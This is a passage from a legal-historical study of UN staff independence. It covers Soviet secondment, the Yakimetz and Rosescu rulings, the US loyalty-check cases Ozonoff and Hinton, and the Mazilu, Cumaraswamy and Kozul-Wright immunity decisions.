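Many governments and officials never fully accepted either Khrushchev's view or Hammarskjöld's. They assumed that most officials would keep some loyalty to their own country, and tried to keep any country or bloc from having too many officials. An Asian Secretariat official told Sciolino that it was "quite understandable" for staff from developing countries to identify with their own states. Viacheslav Ustinov, the Soviet Under Secretary-General in 1983, considered himself impartial but told Heritage that "of course,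 we bring with us our ideology, our friends, our beliefs". Taken at face value, this is close to what Hammarskjöld had said about convictions, although Ustinov's position gave him much less freedom to set his aside.

The UN applied this approach through the desirable ranges. By the mid-1980s, Lichenstein explained, they covered 3,350 professional and senior posts. Each country had a small basic allocation and received more posts according to its share of the budget. The resulting midpoints were 477 posts for the United States, 206 for the Soviet Union and 95 for Britain, and a country could be up to 15 per cent above or below its midpoint.

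Governments treated particular posts as their own even when they had a fair number overall. In 1980 the General Assembly declared in resolution 35/210 that no post should be "the exclusive preserve" of any state, but it also allowed the Secretary-General to replace a departing official on a fixed-term contract with another of the same nationality if the country's representation would otherwise suffer. This suited Moscow very well, since nearly all Soviet officials were on fixed terms. Lichenstein accused Moscow of deliberately staying near the bottom of its range so that it could present the loss of any post as a threat to its fair share. In June 1985 it held 176 posts, and the bottom of its range was 175.

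The Soviet Union defended such preserves most persistently, but it did not start the practice. According to *“Exclusive Preserves” and the New Soviet Policy Toward the UN Secretariat*, several influential states, including the United States, had held senior posts in this way almost since the UN began. A Western ambassador told Sciolino that countries tried to get as many posts as possible for their nationals. "This is wrong," the ambassador said, "but everybody does it." He thought it natural for these employees to report back on what was happening at the UN.

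Western governments used secondment and money too. More than 70 countries had civil servants on loan to the UN in 1984. West Germany and Japan added to the salaries of some of theirs, which broke a UN staff rule. The United States made up any financial loss when its employees returned to government service. The governments that paid these subsidies said New York was expensive. Sciolino knew of no evidence that recipients served their governments while at the UN. Still, an official who expects extra money from home has a reason to stay on good terms with the government that pays it.

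Khrushchev had reason to complain about one bloc running the Secretariat, and sharing out posts can prevent that. But it doesn't help an official under pressure from home, and it encourages governments to think of posts as belonging to them. Jeane Kirkpatrick, the US representative, thought the UN should never have accepted the Soviet form of secondment. Brian Urquhart, who had worked for the UN for 39 years, admitted that not everyone lived up to the old ideal of neutral officials but still defended it, telling Sciolino that people did not throw out the precepts of the Bible because some failed to follow them.

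### The change of Soviet policy

In the late 1980s, under Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet government stopped insisting on secondment and agreed that its nationals could hold permanent UN contracts, as Hammarskjöld had asked in 1957. This removed the main reason the Soviet Union had too few UN officials, which was that few Soviet citizens could stay long enough to build a career.

The results came slowly. In June 1990, 190 officials from the Soviet union, Ukraine and Byelorussia held posts covered by the desirable ranges. Four had permanent contracts and one was on probation for a permanent contract. The UN had not given a career appointment to any Soviet national in these posts during the previous twelve months. By the end of the year, nine of 194 were career officials. Moscow had loosened its control over how long its officials stayed, but not yet over their selection, since it was still sending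 the Secretary-General short lists of candidates.

The Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, before the new policy had changed the staff much. In 2005 Sanjuan told the Los Angeles Times that key political posts in the Secretariat were still reserved for Russians, although he did not think Russia still engaged in the same kind of espionage.

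## Courts and tribunals test both systems, 1980–1990

The Soviet bloc lent its nationals to international organizations and expected to decide when they came home. In the 1980s tribunals had to rule on what an organization could do when an official wanted to stay and his government objected. In the same years two Americans asked US courts to stop the loyalty investigations under Executive Order 10422, which the US government had conducted on American candidates since 1953. The tribunals could judge only the organization's conduct, while the US courts could give orders to the home government.

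### Rosescu and the reversed decision

Rosescu was a Romanian official at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes and inspects civil nuclear energy. Romania objected to extending Rosescu's appointment, and the Agency let Rosescu go. The case went to the ILO Tribunal, which had ruled for Peter Duberg and his UNESCO colleagues in 1955.

The Tribunal decided the case in 1980. According to written comments that the United Nations filed in a later case, the Tribunal found that the IAEA's Director General had changed an earlier decision to comply with a member state's wishes, and not in the interests of the Agency. The UN's lawyers wanted to show that the ruling did not apply to their own dispute, so they had reason to describe it narrowly. Even on their account, the ruling required an executive head to decide what is good for the organization rather than act on a government's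 objection alone.

The Director General's first decision made the case much easier to prove, because the Tribunal could compare it with the second and ask what had changed. Luther Evans's promise to renew contracts at UNESCO had helped Duberg in the same way.

### Yakimetz's last year at the UN

The International Court of Justice's *Application for Review of Judgement No. 333* (1987) gives the facts of the most important secondment case. Vladimir Yakimetz, a Soviet translator, worked at the UN from 1969 to 1974 and returned in December 1977 on a five-year contract. The UN's offer described him as on secondment from the Soviet government, but his letter of appointment did not mention this and said only "None" under "Special Conditions". In 1981 he moved to a UN programme-planning office.

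The International Court of Justice's published pleadings in *Application for Review of Judgement No. 333* show how the UN extended such a contract. In October 1982 the UN asked the Soviet mission to help get the Soviet government's consent to one more year, and the mission agreed in November. This time the letter of appointment described Yakimetz as on secondment, and he accepted it without comment.

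On 8 February 1983 the head of Yakimetz's office told him that he wanted to keep him after his contract ran out in December. But the UN Administrative Tribunal later found evidence that the Soviet authorities had already chosen a replacement, whom they wanted Yakimetz to train. Somebody suggested that he do the training in Moscow, but the UN refused him leave. On 9 February he applied for asylum in the United States. The next day he resigned from all his Soviet posts and assured the Secretary-General, Javier Pérez de Cuéllar, that he would go on doing his UN job.

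Pérez de Cuéllar put Yakimetz on special leave with full pay and, on 11 March 1983, barred him from UN premises. In June the UN promoted him by one grade, though he still could not enter the building. Two years after the ban, the UN told the Court that Yakimetz was at the centre of a controversy between two member states and that his presence might have disrupted the Secretariat.

That autumn Yakimetz asked for another extension "or even better a career appointment". A General Assembly resolution of December 1982 supported his request, saying that fixed-term staff with five years of good service should receive "every reasonable consideration for a career appointment". The head of his office praised his work and was willing to recommend an extension. But on 23 November the personnel office, on instructions from Pérez de Cuéllar's office, told Yakimetz that the UN did not intend to extend his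 contract. The head of his office complained that it was "extraordinary" to decide this without consulting him.

Yakimetz asked for a review. Louis-Pascal Nègre, the head of personnel, replied on 21 December that Yakimetz's position differed from that of most staff because his contract was based on a secondment, so he could not expect renewal "without the involvement of all the parties originally concerned". Nègre added that the Secretary-General could not agree to send Yakimetz's name to the board that considered career appointments.

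Emilio de Olivares, a senior aide to Pérez de Cuéllar, was blunter when he spoke to The New York Times in January 1984: "We didn't extend it because we can't." He said Soviet consent was essential and the Soviets had refused. At about the same time, a UN spokesman said Yakimetz could apply for any post, including his old one. Yakimetz applied on 9 January and received no acknowledgement.

### The UN Tribunal's judgment

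Yakimetz asked the UN Tribunal to rule that nothing in law prevented the UN from employing him further, and that the UN had denied him reasonable consideration. The UN's lawyers then gave up Olivares's position. They accepted that Pérez de Cuéllar could have given Yakimetz a new appointment, although another secondment was "obviously out of the question". They maintained that he had considered a new appointment and decided against it.

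The Tribunal rejected Yakimetz's case on 8 June 1984. It found that he had been on secondment throughout, so a renewal needed the agreement of everyone involved, including the Soviet government. He therefore had no "legal expectancy", the tribunals' term for a well-founded expectation of further work that an organization must honour. He did have a right to reasonable consideration for a career post, but the Tribunal decided he had received it, mainly because Nègre had written that the Secretary-General had given "careful consideration" to the issues Yakimetz raised. It criticized Pérez de Cuéllar for not saying so clearly at the time, but thought this had done Yakimetz no harm.

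Endre Ustor, the Tribunal's president, agreed with the result but took a stricter view of secondment. He thought the UN could not extend a seconded official's contract, or convert it into another kind of appointment, without the government's consent. Arnold Kean, a vice-president, dissented. In his view, Nègre had wrongly assumed that an official with no expectancy of renewal could not receive a career appointment, and the Tribunal should have set the decision aside.

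### The International Court's opinion of 1987

By the 1980s a staff member who lost before the UN Tribunal could have the International Court review the decision only if a committee of member states agreed that the request had a substantial basis. An official who complained that a government had too much influence over his career therefore needed the votes of governments to get a hearing. In Yakimetz's case, the committee asked the Court whether the Tribunal had failed to deal with the alleged legal obstacle to employing him, and whether it had made a mistake about the UN Charter.

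The Court answered no to both questions on 27 May 1987, unanimously on the first. It found the Tribunal's reasoning unclear, but thought the Tribunal had implicitly decided that no absolute obstacle existed. Pérez de Cuéllar could have offered Yakimetz a career post but did not have to.

The Court split eleven to three on the second question. The majority said its role was not to retry the case or replace the Tribunal's view of the merits with its own. According to the summary by the United Nations (1987), the Court acknowledged that the Tribunal could have taken the officials' public statements as evidence that the lack of Soviet consent had weighed more heavily than Pérez de Cuéllar was ready to admit, but the Tribunal had not done so. The Court said that if this was a mistake, it was not a mistake of law about the Charter's rule on appointments.

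Yakimetz also relied on Article 100's ban on taking instructions from governments. He argued that Pérez de Cuéllar had wrongly believed he needed Moscow's permission, not that he had simply obeyed Moscow. The Court replied that the Tribunal had not found that Pérez de Cuéllar believed he needed permission.

The International Court of Justice's press release *The Court gives its Advisory Opinion on an Application for Review* (1987) reports that the Court saw no evidence that a member state had broken its own duty under Article 100. According to the Court, even such evidence would not have justified a finding on this by the Tribunal, whose job was to settle disputes between staff and the UN. An official could therefore complain to the Tribunal that the UN had given in to pressure, but not that a government had applied it.

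The Tribunal had also made worrying remarks about nationality. It cited a "widely-held belief", recorded in 1953, that officials who broke their ties with their home country no longer qualified for UN employment. If the UN applied this belief as a rule, a government could end an official's career by making it impossible for him to go home. The Court pointed out that these were the opinions of some delegates in a committee and that the General Assembly had never adopted them in a resolution. However, it did not call the Tribunal's remarks an error of law.

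### The dissents

Judges Schwebel, Jennings and Evensen voted against the majority on the second question. Schwebel (1987), in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Schwebel*, argued that Yakimetz had received no consideration for a career post. In his letter, Nègre had given the secondment as the reason for not sending Yakimetz's name forward, and Schwebel could not see how anyone could read this as proof that Yakimetz had been considered. He added that neither Pérez de Cuéllar nor the Court had produced "one scrap of evidence" of the alleged consideration.

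Schwebel also cited the ban on Yakimetz entering the building. He found it hard to believe that the UN was seriously considering Yakimetz for a permanent post when it thought that even his eating lunch in the cafeteria might be disruptive. The UN's failure to answer his January 1984 application also suggested that it was not seriously considering him. Pérez de Cuéllar's lawyers might have explained that the UN did not reply because Yakimetz had just gone to the Tribunal, but they never did.

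Schwebel argued that because the Assembly makes staff regulations under the Charter, a Secretary-General who ignores one makes an error relating to the Charter, as does a tribunal that fails to notice. He thought the Assembly had intended the Court to review the merits in such cases. He also warned that administrative tribunals would be pointless if an executive's later assurance could settle what had happened.

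Schwebel seems right about the facts. Olivares and Nègre both described the secondment as an obstacle when the UN made its decision, and its lawyers conceded only after Yakimetz had sued that no such obstacle existed. The majority had a respectable reason for caution, since a court that reopens the facts of every staff dispute becomes a second tribunal. But its caution left Yakimetz with only his pay up to the end of his contract.

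### When a government's consent matters

Taken together, the two cases give fairly clear rules about consent, although they come from different tribunals:

- An organization needs the government's consent to extend a secondment, since the government is a party to the loan.
- It does not need consent to give the same person a new appointment of its own when the loan ends. The UN conceded this in Yakimetz's case, and the Court understood the Tribunal to have accepted it.
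- The official has no right to the new appointment, only to whatever consideration the organization's rules promise.
- An executive head may not let an official go merely because a government wants it.

The last rule is hard to enforce. The UN argued that Rosescu's case was different because Pérez de Cuéllar had weighed all the circumstances, including conflicting approaches from member states. It noted that any decision would have pleased one of them. This argument has some merit, because a decision can suit a government without being made for it. But Olivares had given the Soviet refusal as the reason, and the Tribunal accepted a general assurance instead of asking for an explanation.

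Governments did not agree on the rules either. The United States told the Court that an organization that accepts an official on loan does not implicitly promise to get his government's consent before employing him afterwards. The Soviet Union argued that the lack of a three-way agreement was a legal obstacle to extending Yakimetz's contract, and that his decision to seek permanent residence in the United States was an obstacle to a new one. In comments filed alongside those of the United Nations, Yakimetz observed that only Pérez de Cuéllar and the Soviet government had defended the judgment, and that they disagreed about whether the Tribunal had found legal obstacles to employing him. The Soviet government thought it had, and Pérez de Cuéllar thought it had not.

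In 1957 Hammarskjöld had offered to seek Soviet approval for permanent contracts. By 1987 it was clear that the law did not require this approval, but a seconded official who had broken with his government still needed a Secretary-General willing to act without it.

### Ozonoff v. Berzak

While the United States was arguing that a UN career should not depend on Soviet consent, its Justice Department was defending the American loyalty check in federal court. The first of the two challengers was David Ozonoff, a doctor and expert in health planning. Breyer (1984) wrote the judgment in *Ozonoff v. Berzak* for a federal appeals court in Boston.

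Ozonoff had been through the procedure once before, after applying in 1970 to spend six months writing a monograph for the World Health Organization (WHO). The FBI investigated his background, the State Department made inquiries abroad, and several months later the government cleared him. WHO hired him and later showed interest in employing him again, but it would not proceed with his new application until he submitted to another check. WHO had such an arrangement with the United States and apparently with no other country.

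Ozonoff first had to show that he had standing, which in American courts means that he had suffered a real injury or faced one. The government called his injury speculative because he might drop his application, the FBI might not investigate him, the Loyalty Board would probably clear him, and WHO might hire him even if the Board did not. Breyer replied that the injury began much earlier, with what courts call a chilling effect. Anyone who wanted a WHO job and read the order would think twice about joining certain groups or expressing certain opinions. In 1972 the Supreme Court had ruled that people who objected only to the Army's collection of information on protests could not sue, but they had not been at risk of losing a job.

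Breyer also inferred from the full investigation in 1970 that Ozonoff's file must contain something adverse. This inference is doubtful, because under Truman's original order the FBI fully investigated all internationally recruited staff. But Breyer did not need it, since the chilling effect was enough to give Ozonoff standing.

The main issue was whether the order was overbroad, meaning that it covered constitutionally protected speech or associations as well as conduct that the government may punish. Breyer concentrated on two of the grounds for doubting someone's loyalty, advocacy of sedition and advocacy of revolution. President Ford had left both in place in 1975 when he narrowed the ground about political groups.

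The First Amendment allows the government to punish advocacy of force only if the advocacy is meant to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to do so. The order had no such limit. Breyer noted that the Supreme Court had already rejected a state loyalty oath with similar wording, partly because "revolution" could include any rapid or fundamental change. The Court had asked whether someone could still support American participation in a world government under the oath.

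The government again argued, as it had since 1953, that the Board only gave advice. Breyer saw no evidence that international organizations routinely ignored this advice, and he thought a finding of doubtful loyalty would very probably keep an applicant from getting the job. The government also cited the President's wide powers in foreign affairs. Breyer answered that Ozonoff was a doctor who wanted to fight disease for an international employer, so the government had less reason to check his loyalty than a defence-plant worker's.

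The appeals court ruled that the order was unlawful as applied to people seeking work at WHO, and that the government could not make Ozonoff undergo an investigation. The lower court had held that the President had no power to issue such an order. Breyer left that question open because the First Amendment was enough to decide the case.

### Hinton v. Devine

In 1980 the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) hired William Hinton, a Pennsylvania farmer who had studied agriculture at Cornell and written several books about China, as a consultant for six months on a grassland project in Inner Mongolia. He received a loyalty clearance then and in each of the next two years. In 1983 FAO was considering him again, but the clearance did not come, and an FAO official told him it could not complete the arrangements without one. He went back to the project anyway, as an employee of the Chinese government.

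The delay in Hinton's clearance lasted about twenty months. He sued early in 1984, and the clearance arrived on 5 April, eight days after a conference with the judge. Hinton blamed the delay on his political writing. The government disputed this, and the court did not rule on the cause.

In *Hinton v. Devine* (1986), Judge Troutman rejected the government's claim that Hinton's clearance had ended the dispute. Hinton had lost a job in 1983 and was likely to need clearance again. Three quick approvals before 1983 had not protected him from a long delay, and the FAO might prefer a candidate whose clearance arrived on time.

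Troutman agreed with Breyer that the order was overbroad, and examined its vagueness in more detail. A rule is unconstitutionally vague if ordinary people have to guess what it covers. The order did not define "loyalty" or the "derogatory information" that investigators were looking for, and the government admitted that its list of suspect activities was incomplete. Troutman compared the order to a law against "bad acts" that left the police to decide what these were.

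Troutman then found fault with every ground on the list. Some of his examples are good. A former State Department official who had lost a policy argument, for instance, might discover years later that someone had recorded his position as preferring another country's interests. Troutman was less convincing on sabotage and espionage, which he considered too vague because the order did not require a criminal conviction. An employer can reasonably worry about strong evidence of spying even without a prosecution.

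Troutman's argument about the procedure was stronger. He concluded that the promised hearing could become "a sham" because the Board could pass on adverse information before the person had a chance to answer it. He also cited testimony to Congress about the 1964 budget. By 1963 only one person had lost a post on loyalty grounds, but in many instances the UN had decided "not to select for that particular reason". This is the best evidence that the order mainly affected applicants, most of whom would never have known why they were rejected.

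The Justice Department's defence of the order was hard to reconcile with the Charter. The department argued that all Americans at international organizations were in effect representatives of the United States. It also warned that an organization might put someone like Hinton on a team balanced among member states and wrongly assume that American interests were fairly represented. Hammarskjöld had rejected a similar view of international staff from Khrushchev. Troutman objected to the department's argument on constitutional grounds, because it defined loyalty as holding political opinions the government approved of.

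### The injunction and the order since 1986

Troutman's ruling of 8 April 1986 went much further than Breyer's. He announced that he would invalidate the order and forbid the government to enforce it "in its entirety". The ruling covered the UN and every other organization with a clearance arrangement, and existing staff as well as applicants. The government had asked him to strike out only the unconstitutional parts or to interpret them narrowly. He refused because he thought that nothing enforceable would be left and that rewriting the order was not a court's job.

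In March 1986, while the case was pending, the Office of Personnel Management had tried to repair the scheme by proposing clearer wording for the Board's regulations. Troutman welcomed the effort but noted that the order itself would stay the same, and he called for a "thorough and thoughtful overhaul" of the whole programme.

Like Breyer, he did not decide whether a president may investigate Americans who want to work for international organizations. A president could therefore issue a narrower order, perhaps one limited to evidence of espionage and to posts where a spy could do serious harm. The government would then have to explain why it needed the investigations, and a court might still hold that the president lacked the power to order them.

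An injunction stops officials from enforcing an executive order but does not repeal it. The Office of the Federal Register still publishes the amended text of Executive Order 10422, and the Code of Federal Regulations contains the Board's rules. Their publication does not show that the government may enforce them or that any American still needs a clearance.

### What the winners could use

Ozonoff and Hinton each won a ruling against their own government, which Duberg, Yakimetz and the Americans dismissed in 1952 could not get from a tribunal. Hinton's case led to an injunction against the whole programme, but it did not restore the season with FAO that he had lost in 1983.

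They could win because the American system was public. Truman had published his order, so a judge could compare its standard with the Constitution. The courts were also independent enough to rule against a president on a matter he considered foreign policy. Even so, the first appeals court ruling came 31 years after Truman signed the order and about five years after Ozonoff swore his affidavit.

Officials from many other countries have no comparable way to challenge their governments in court. Yakimetz could not realistically challenge the Soviet refusal in a Moscow court, so he could only sue the UN. The American rulings also protected political speech and fair procedure rather than the independence of international staff. They would be little help to an American whose government used a promotion or a pension to influence his work, because the government could do that without asking about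 his politics.

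## Immunity against one's own state, 1989–2026

The American rulings of the 1980s rested on the US Constitution, so they were little help to officials of other nationalities. Those officials instead have functional immunity under the 1946 Convention, but some governments argued that it applied only abroad. The International Court of Justice first ruled on this question in December 1989.

### Mazilu and the travel permit

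In 1984 the UN Commission on Human Rights elected Dumitru Mazilu, a Romanian whom his government had nominated, to its sub-commission on discrimination and minorities. The next year the sub-commission asked him to write a report on human rights and young people. He was an expert on mission, someone who performs a task for the UN without joining its staff. Section 22 of the Convention gives such experts functional immunity for the task.

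When the sub-commission met in Geneva in August 1987, Mazilu did not appear. Romania said he had had a heart attack. In a letter that reached the UN in January 1988, Mazilu confirmed that he had been in hospital twice, but said the government had also forced him out of his official posts and was refusing him a travel permit, although he was willing to come. He later wrote that a special commission from the foreign ministry had asked him to give up the report "voluntarily", that he had refused, and that he and his family were under strong pressure. The International Court of Justice's *Applicability of Article VI, Section 22, of the Convention* (1989) gives both accounts without deciding between them.

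Mazilu's illness alone does not explain how Romania behaved. Telegrams inviting him to Geneva never reached him, and the UN's information centre in Bucharest could not find him. When the UN asked to send someone to see him, a Romanian diplomat refused, saying the case was an internal matter "between a citizen and his own Government". Romania also passed on an offer from another Romanian, Ion Diaconu, to write the report instead. Mazilu got his text to Geneva in instalments, through various channels, and the UN circulated it in July 1989. Romania protested that since his illness he had lacked the "intellectual capacity" for objective work.

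Romania argued that an occasional rapporteur was not an expert on mission. Even if he was, it said, his privileges began only when he set out on a journey for the UN, and in his own country he had immunity only for what he said or wrote for his mission. On this view, a government could deprive an expert of most of his protection by keeping him at home.

The Court rejected these arguments on 15 December 1989, in an opinion that its press release describes as unanimous. The judges accepted that "mission" had originally implied a journey, but said it now covers any task entrusted to someone. The Convention stops national delegates, but not officials or experts, from using their main immunities against their own country. The judges thought the reason was obvious, since delegates represent their states, whereas officials and experts need to be independent of every state, including their own.

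The Court also relied on reservations, which are declarations by a state joining a treaty that it does not accept part of it. Canada, Laos, Nepal, Thailand, Turkey and the United States had made reservations about their own nationals or residents under the article on officials, and Mexico and the United States had done so under the article on experts. They would not have needed these reservations if the Convention had never applied to their nationals. The Court concluded that an expert can invoke immunity against his own state unless that state has made a valid reservation to Section 22. Its reasoning also covered officials, although the UN had asked only about Mazilu.

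Romania had made a different reservation, to Section 30, which sends disputes about the Convention to the Court and makes the Court's opinion decisive for both sides. Most of the Soviet bloc had made the same reservation. The UN's Economic and Social Council avoided this obstacle by asking for an ordinary advisory opinion under the Charter, which did not require Romania's consent but left Romania with no duty to accept the answer.

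The Council had also limited its question to whether Section 22 applied to Mazilu. It did not ask what privileges he had or whether Romania had violated them, so the Court never decided whether refusing him a travel permit was illegal. Nicolae Ceaușescu's government fell a week after the opinion, so nobody found out whether it would have complied.

### Cumaraswamy and the Secretary-General's finding

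Ten years later Malaysia conceded the point about nationality, but disputed with the UN who decides whether an expert made a statement as part of his job. Param Cumaraswamy, a Malaysian lawyer, was the UN's special rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers. In November 1995 a British magazine, *International Commercial Litigation*, quoted him in an article on the Malaysian courts. He said that one case looked like "a very obvious, perhaps even glaring example of judge-choosing", though he stressed that he had not finished investigating.

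Companies and a lawyer connected with the case sued him for defamation in Kuala Lumpur, and others followed. By November 1997 he faced four suits for a total of about 280 million ringgit ($112 million), according to the International Court of Justice's *Difference Relating to Immunity from Legal Process of a Special Rapporteur* (1999). There is no evidence that the Malaysian government organized the suits, but it was responsible for telling the courts about his immunity and did so badly.

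Secretary-General Kofi Annan found that Cumaraswamy had given the interview as part of his mission and was therefore immune. Malaysia's foreign minister did not pass this finding on to the court. Instead he gave it a certificate stating that Cumaraswamy had immunity "only" for words spoken in the course of his mission. The United Nations pointed out that the word "only" is not in the Convention, and that adding it encouraged the judges to decide for themselves whether the interview was part of his mission. By its own count, the UN sent Malaysia 20 communications about the case in a little over two years and received two replies.

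The High Court treated Annan's finding as an opinion that did not bind it. The Court of Appeal agreed that Malaysian judges should decide in what capacity Cumaraswamy had spoken. According to the United Nations' summary of the ruling, the judges accepted that the Secretary-General could waive immunity but not that he could declare the words official. In February 1998 the Federal Court refused a further appeal and described Cumaraswamy as "an unpaid, part-time provider of information". That summer, before any trial had begun, he received bills for 860,000 ringgit (about $215,000) in his opponents' legal costs.

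Malaysia had joined the Convention in 1957 without reservations, so this time the UN could use Section 30, and both sides had to accept the Court's opinion as decisive. On 29 April 1999 the Court decided in favour of Cumaraswamy on every point:

| What the Court decided | Vote |
|---|---|
| Cumaraswamy was immune from legal process of every kind over the interview. | 14 to 1 |
| The government should have told its courts about the Secretary-General's finding. | 13 to 2 |
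| The courts should have settled the question of immunity first, before anything else. | 14 to 1 |
| Cumaraswamy must not bear any costs the courts imposed on him. | Unanimous |

The rule on timing is as important as the immunity itself, because a defendant who must go through a full trial to establish his immunity has already suffered most of what immunity should prevent. Costs of $215,000 would frighten most part-time experts into silence, even if they won.

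The Court did not go as far as the UN wanted on who decides whether an act is official. Annan's lawyers argued that he alone could decide, and that a government that disagreed had to take the matter to the International Court. Germany, Sweden and Costa Rica supported this. Britain and the United States thought that national courts should give his finding great weight unless there were compelling reasons against it. The judges noted that the Economic and Social Council had not asked them about exclusive authority. They held that the Secretary-General's finding creates a presumption that national courts can set aside only "for the most compelling reasons".

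They did not say what such a reason might be. This leaves a government some room, especially if it has secret evidence that it says proves its national was a spy. But the Secretary-General's finding still comes first, and a national court needs an exceptional reason to reject it. *Separate Opinion of Vice-President Weeramantry* (1999) gives the best argument for deferring to him. The Secretary-General knows better than a local judge what a UN job involves, and if each country's courts decided for themselves, the same rapporteur would have different protection in different countries. Weeramantry added that a state's duties towards UN personnel apply "even more strongly" when they are its own nationals working at home.

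The Court also addressed the objection that immunity leaves injured people without a remedy. The Convention requires the UN to provide another way to settle such claims, so the companies could have pursued the UN instead of Cumaraswamy.

### How the Secretary-General waives immunity

The rule in Cumaraswamy's case protects people only if the Secretary-General supports them. The same person can decide that an act was private or lift the immunity for an official one. The decision has four steps:

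1. A government asks the UN to lift immunity, or the official reports a problem. Staff must report any question about their immunity to the Secretary-General immediately.
2. The Secretary-General, in practice usually through the UN's Office of Legal Affairs, decides whether the person has immunity for the act in question. An official with only functional immunity has none for a private act, so there is nothing to waive. Some senior officials have diplomatic immunity, which covers their private lives too.
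3. If immunity does apply, the Secretary-General has to waive it when he thinks the case meets both conditions in Section 20: immunity would impede the course of justice, and lifting it would not harm the UN's interests.
4. The UN tells the government what he has decided and, under Section 21, has to cooperate with the national authorities.

The same two conditions apply to experts on mission. Only the Security Council can waive the Secretary-General's immunity, so a permanent member could presumably veto a waiver.

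Most waivers of immunity have nothing to do with politics. Richard Kozul-Wright, a director at the UN's trade and development agency in Geneva, rented a flat there with his then wife, also a senior UN official, for 10,175 Swiss francs a month. They moved out in February 2012, more than a year before the lease ended, because she had a neurological illness and her doctor advised a shorter commute. Their landlord claimed nine months' rent. Under an agreement between Switzerland and the UN, Kozul-Wright had diplomatic immunity, so the landlord could not sue him until the UN lifted it.

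On 12 October 2012 the Swiss government asked the UN to waive Kozul-Wright's immunity. A UN lawyer in Geneva advised him to settle and forwarded his objections to New York, where an Assistant Secretary-General approved the waiver a month after the request. A Geneva court ordered the couple to pay 90,450 francs plus interest. In 2016 the UN took eleven days to waive his immunity again so that the landlord could enforce the judgment. Kozul-Wright had called the claim an attempt to "harass and extort money", and he challenged the waiver in the UN's internal courts.

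Waiver is also important for prosecuting corruption. In September 2005 American prosecutors accused Vladimir Kuznetsov, a Russian who chaired the UN committee that advises on its budget, of laundering bribes from companies that wanted UN contracts. Annan waived his immunity at the request of the United States, the host state, and the FBI arrested him. A New York jury convicted him in 2007. Both conditions in Section 20 were easy to satisfy, since immunity would have blocked a serious criminal case and the UN had no interest in protecting a man who took money from its suppliers. Russia had no right to veto the waiver or to demand it.

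Governments sometimes complain that the UN is too reluctant to waive immunity, as Malaysia did in Cumaraswamy's case. The UN answered that neither Malaysia nor the companies had ever asked for a waiver. It also gave the Court about twenty documents to show that it waived immunity when the conditions were met and did not claim it for acts unrelated to UN work.

### Whether officials can contest a waiver

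Kozul-Wright lost his case in the UN Dispute Tribunal, the first-instance internal court, but the judge accepted that staff could challenge a waiver of immunity there. The judge reasoned that immunity was part of their terms of employment and that losing it could have dramatic effects. The Secretary-General had won the case but appealed against this part of the judgment. In *Kozul-Wright v. Secretary-General of the United Nations* (2018), the United Nations Appeals Tribunal upheld the appeal, so staff could no longer challenge a waiver in the Dispute Tribunal.

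The appeal judges held that a waiver is an "executive or political" decision and that UN tribunals can review only administrative ones. Immunity belongs to the UN and comes from agreements with its member states. When a government requests a waiver, the Secretary-General has to weigh the UN's obligations to that state, and the considerations may be political. The judges were also concerned that if staff could appeal, a tribunal might suspend a waiver and delay a national court case for months. In a criminal investigation, the Secretary-General might have to waive immunity without telling the official, to protect evidence or witnesses.

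This argument is persuasive in cases of bribery or unpaid rent. It is much less persuasive when an official's own government wants to prosecute him for his work, because political considerations are then most likely to lead the Secretary-General to the wrong decision. The danger of delay also does not justify excluding all review. A tribunal could review a waiver of immunity afterwards and award compensation without interrupting the national case, but the judges did not discuss this option.

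The Appeals Tribunal set a limit on the power three years later. Leonid Dolgopolov, a Russian junior administrator in New York, wanted to sue a Ukrainian ambassador who had reportedly said that half of the Russians on the UN's staff were spies. He also wanted to sue the United States over the conditions of his visa. He had to give 48 hours' notice before travelling more than 25 miles from Columbus Circle in Manhattan and renew the visa every year, which could take four months. The UN told him he needed a waiver for either suit, refused to grant one, and cited *Kozul-Wright* to argue that he could not appeal.

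In *Leonid Dolgopolov v. Secretary-General of the United Nations* (2021), the United Nations Appeals Tribunal rejected this use of its earlier ruling. Immunity protects officials from being sued but does not prevent them from suing others. Nobody was suing Dolgopolov, so he had no immunity to waive, and the Secretary-General's lawyer could not cite any other rule requiring Dolgopolov to get permission. He still lost, partly because he had not first requested an internal review of one decision and partly because the other did not affect his contract. But on the tribunal's reasoning, officials would not need a waiver to sue their own governments, unless the UN finds another rule that forbids it. They might still have to go to the Secretary-General if the trial required them to disclose confidential UN business.

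### How a Secretary-General could give way

Suppose a government arrests one of its nationals over a UN report that embarrassed it, charges him with espionage, and asks the Secretary-General to confirm that spying is not part of the man's job. If the Secretary-General confirms this without looking at the evidence, he does not have to waive immunity, because he has found that it never applied. He could also stay silent. The national court would then lack the finding on which the strong presumption in Cumaraswamy's case depends. Sir Eric Drummond's silence over Giuseppe Rocca in 1927 shows how tempting silence can be when the government is powerful.

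An official has few ways to stop the Secretary-General from waiving immunity. The UN's tribunals will not review a waiver, and the Appeals Tribunal noted that other international tribunals have taken the same view. It suggested that the International Court of Justice could consider disputes over waiver under Section 30, but that section covers only disputes between states, or between the UN and a state. If the Secretary-General and the home government agree that the official should stand trial, they have no dispute for the Court to settle. Another member state could in theory bring a case against the home government, but it would need a strong reason to do so for a foreigner.

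Section 20 helps the Secretary-General refuse, because letting a government try an official for official work damages the UN's interests. The second condition is then not met, and he has no right to waive immunity. The Office of Legal Affairs can tell him this and show him how his predecessors handled similar requests. Staff unions, journalists and other governments can create trouble for him if he decides badly. All this constrains a Secretary-General who wants to keep his staff's trust, but less than an appeal would, and outside pressure works only if someone beyond his office hears about the case in time.

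### States that ignored immunity

The UN's record so far suggests that abusive waivers of immunity are a smaller danger than governments' arrests of their own nationals without requesting a waiver. In August 1979 Polish authorities arrested Alicja Wesolowska, a UN secretary who was visiting Warsaw on her way to a new post in Mongolia. A military court sentenced her to seven years in prison for espionage in March 1980, after a closed trial. She was released in early 1984, after about four and a half years.

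Functional immunity would not have covered real espionage. But the Secretary-General could not make an informed finding about her conduct without access to her and to the evidence, and because her trial was secret, he had neither. Poland had made the same reservation to Section 30 as Romania, so the UN could not have obtained an opinion binding on Poland. It could have asked for a non-binding one, as it later did for Mazilu, but did not.

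Aydin Sefa Akay had more protection than Wesolowska. He was a Turkish judge at the UN body that finishes the work of the tribunals for Rwanda and the former Yugoslavia, and his post gave him diplomatic immunity. The police arrested him in September 2016, after the failed coup against President Erdoğan, and searched him and his house. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Judgment concerning Türkiye* (2024), he was working remotely for the UN from his home in Istanbul at the time.

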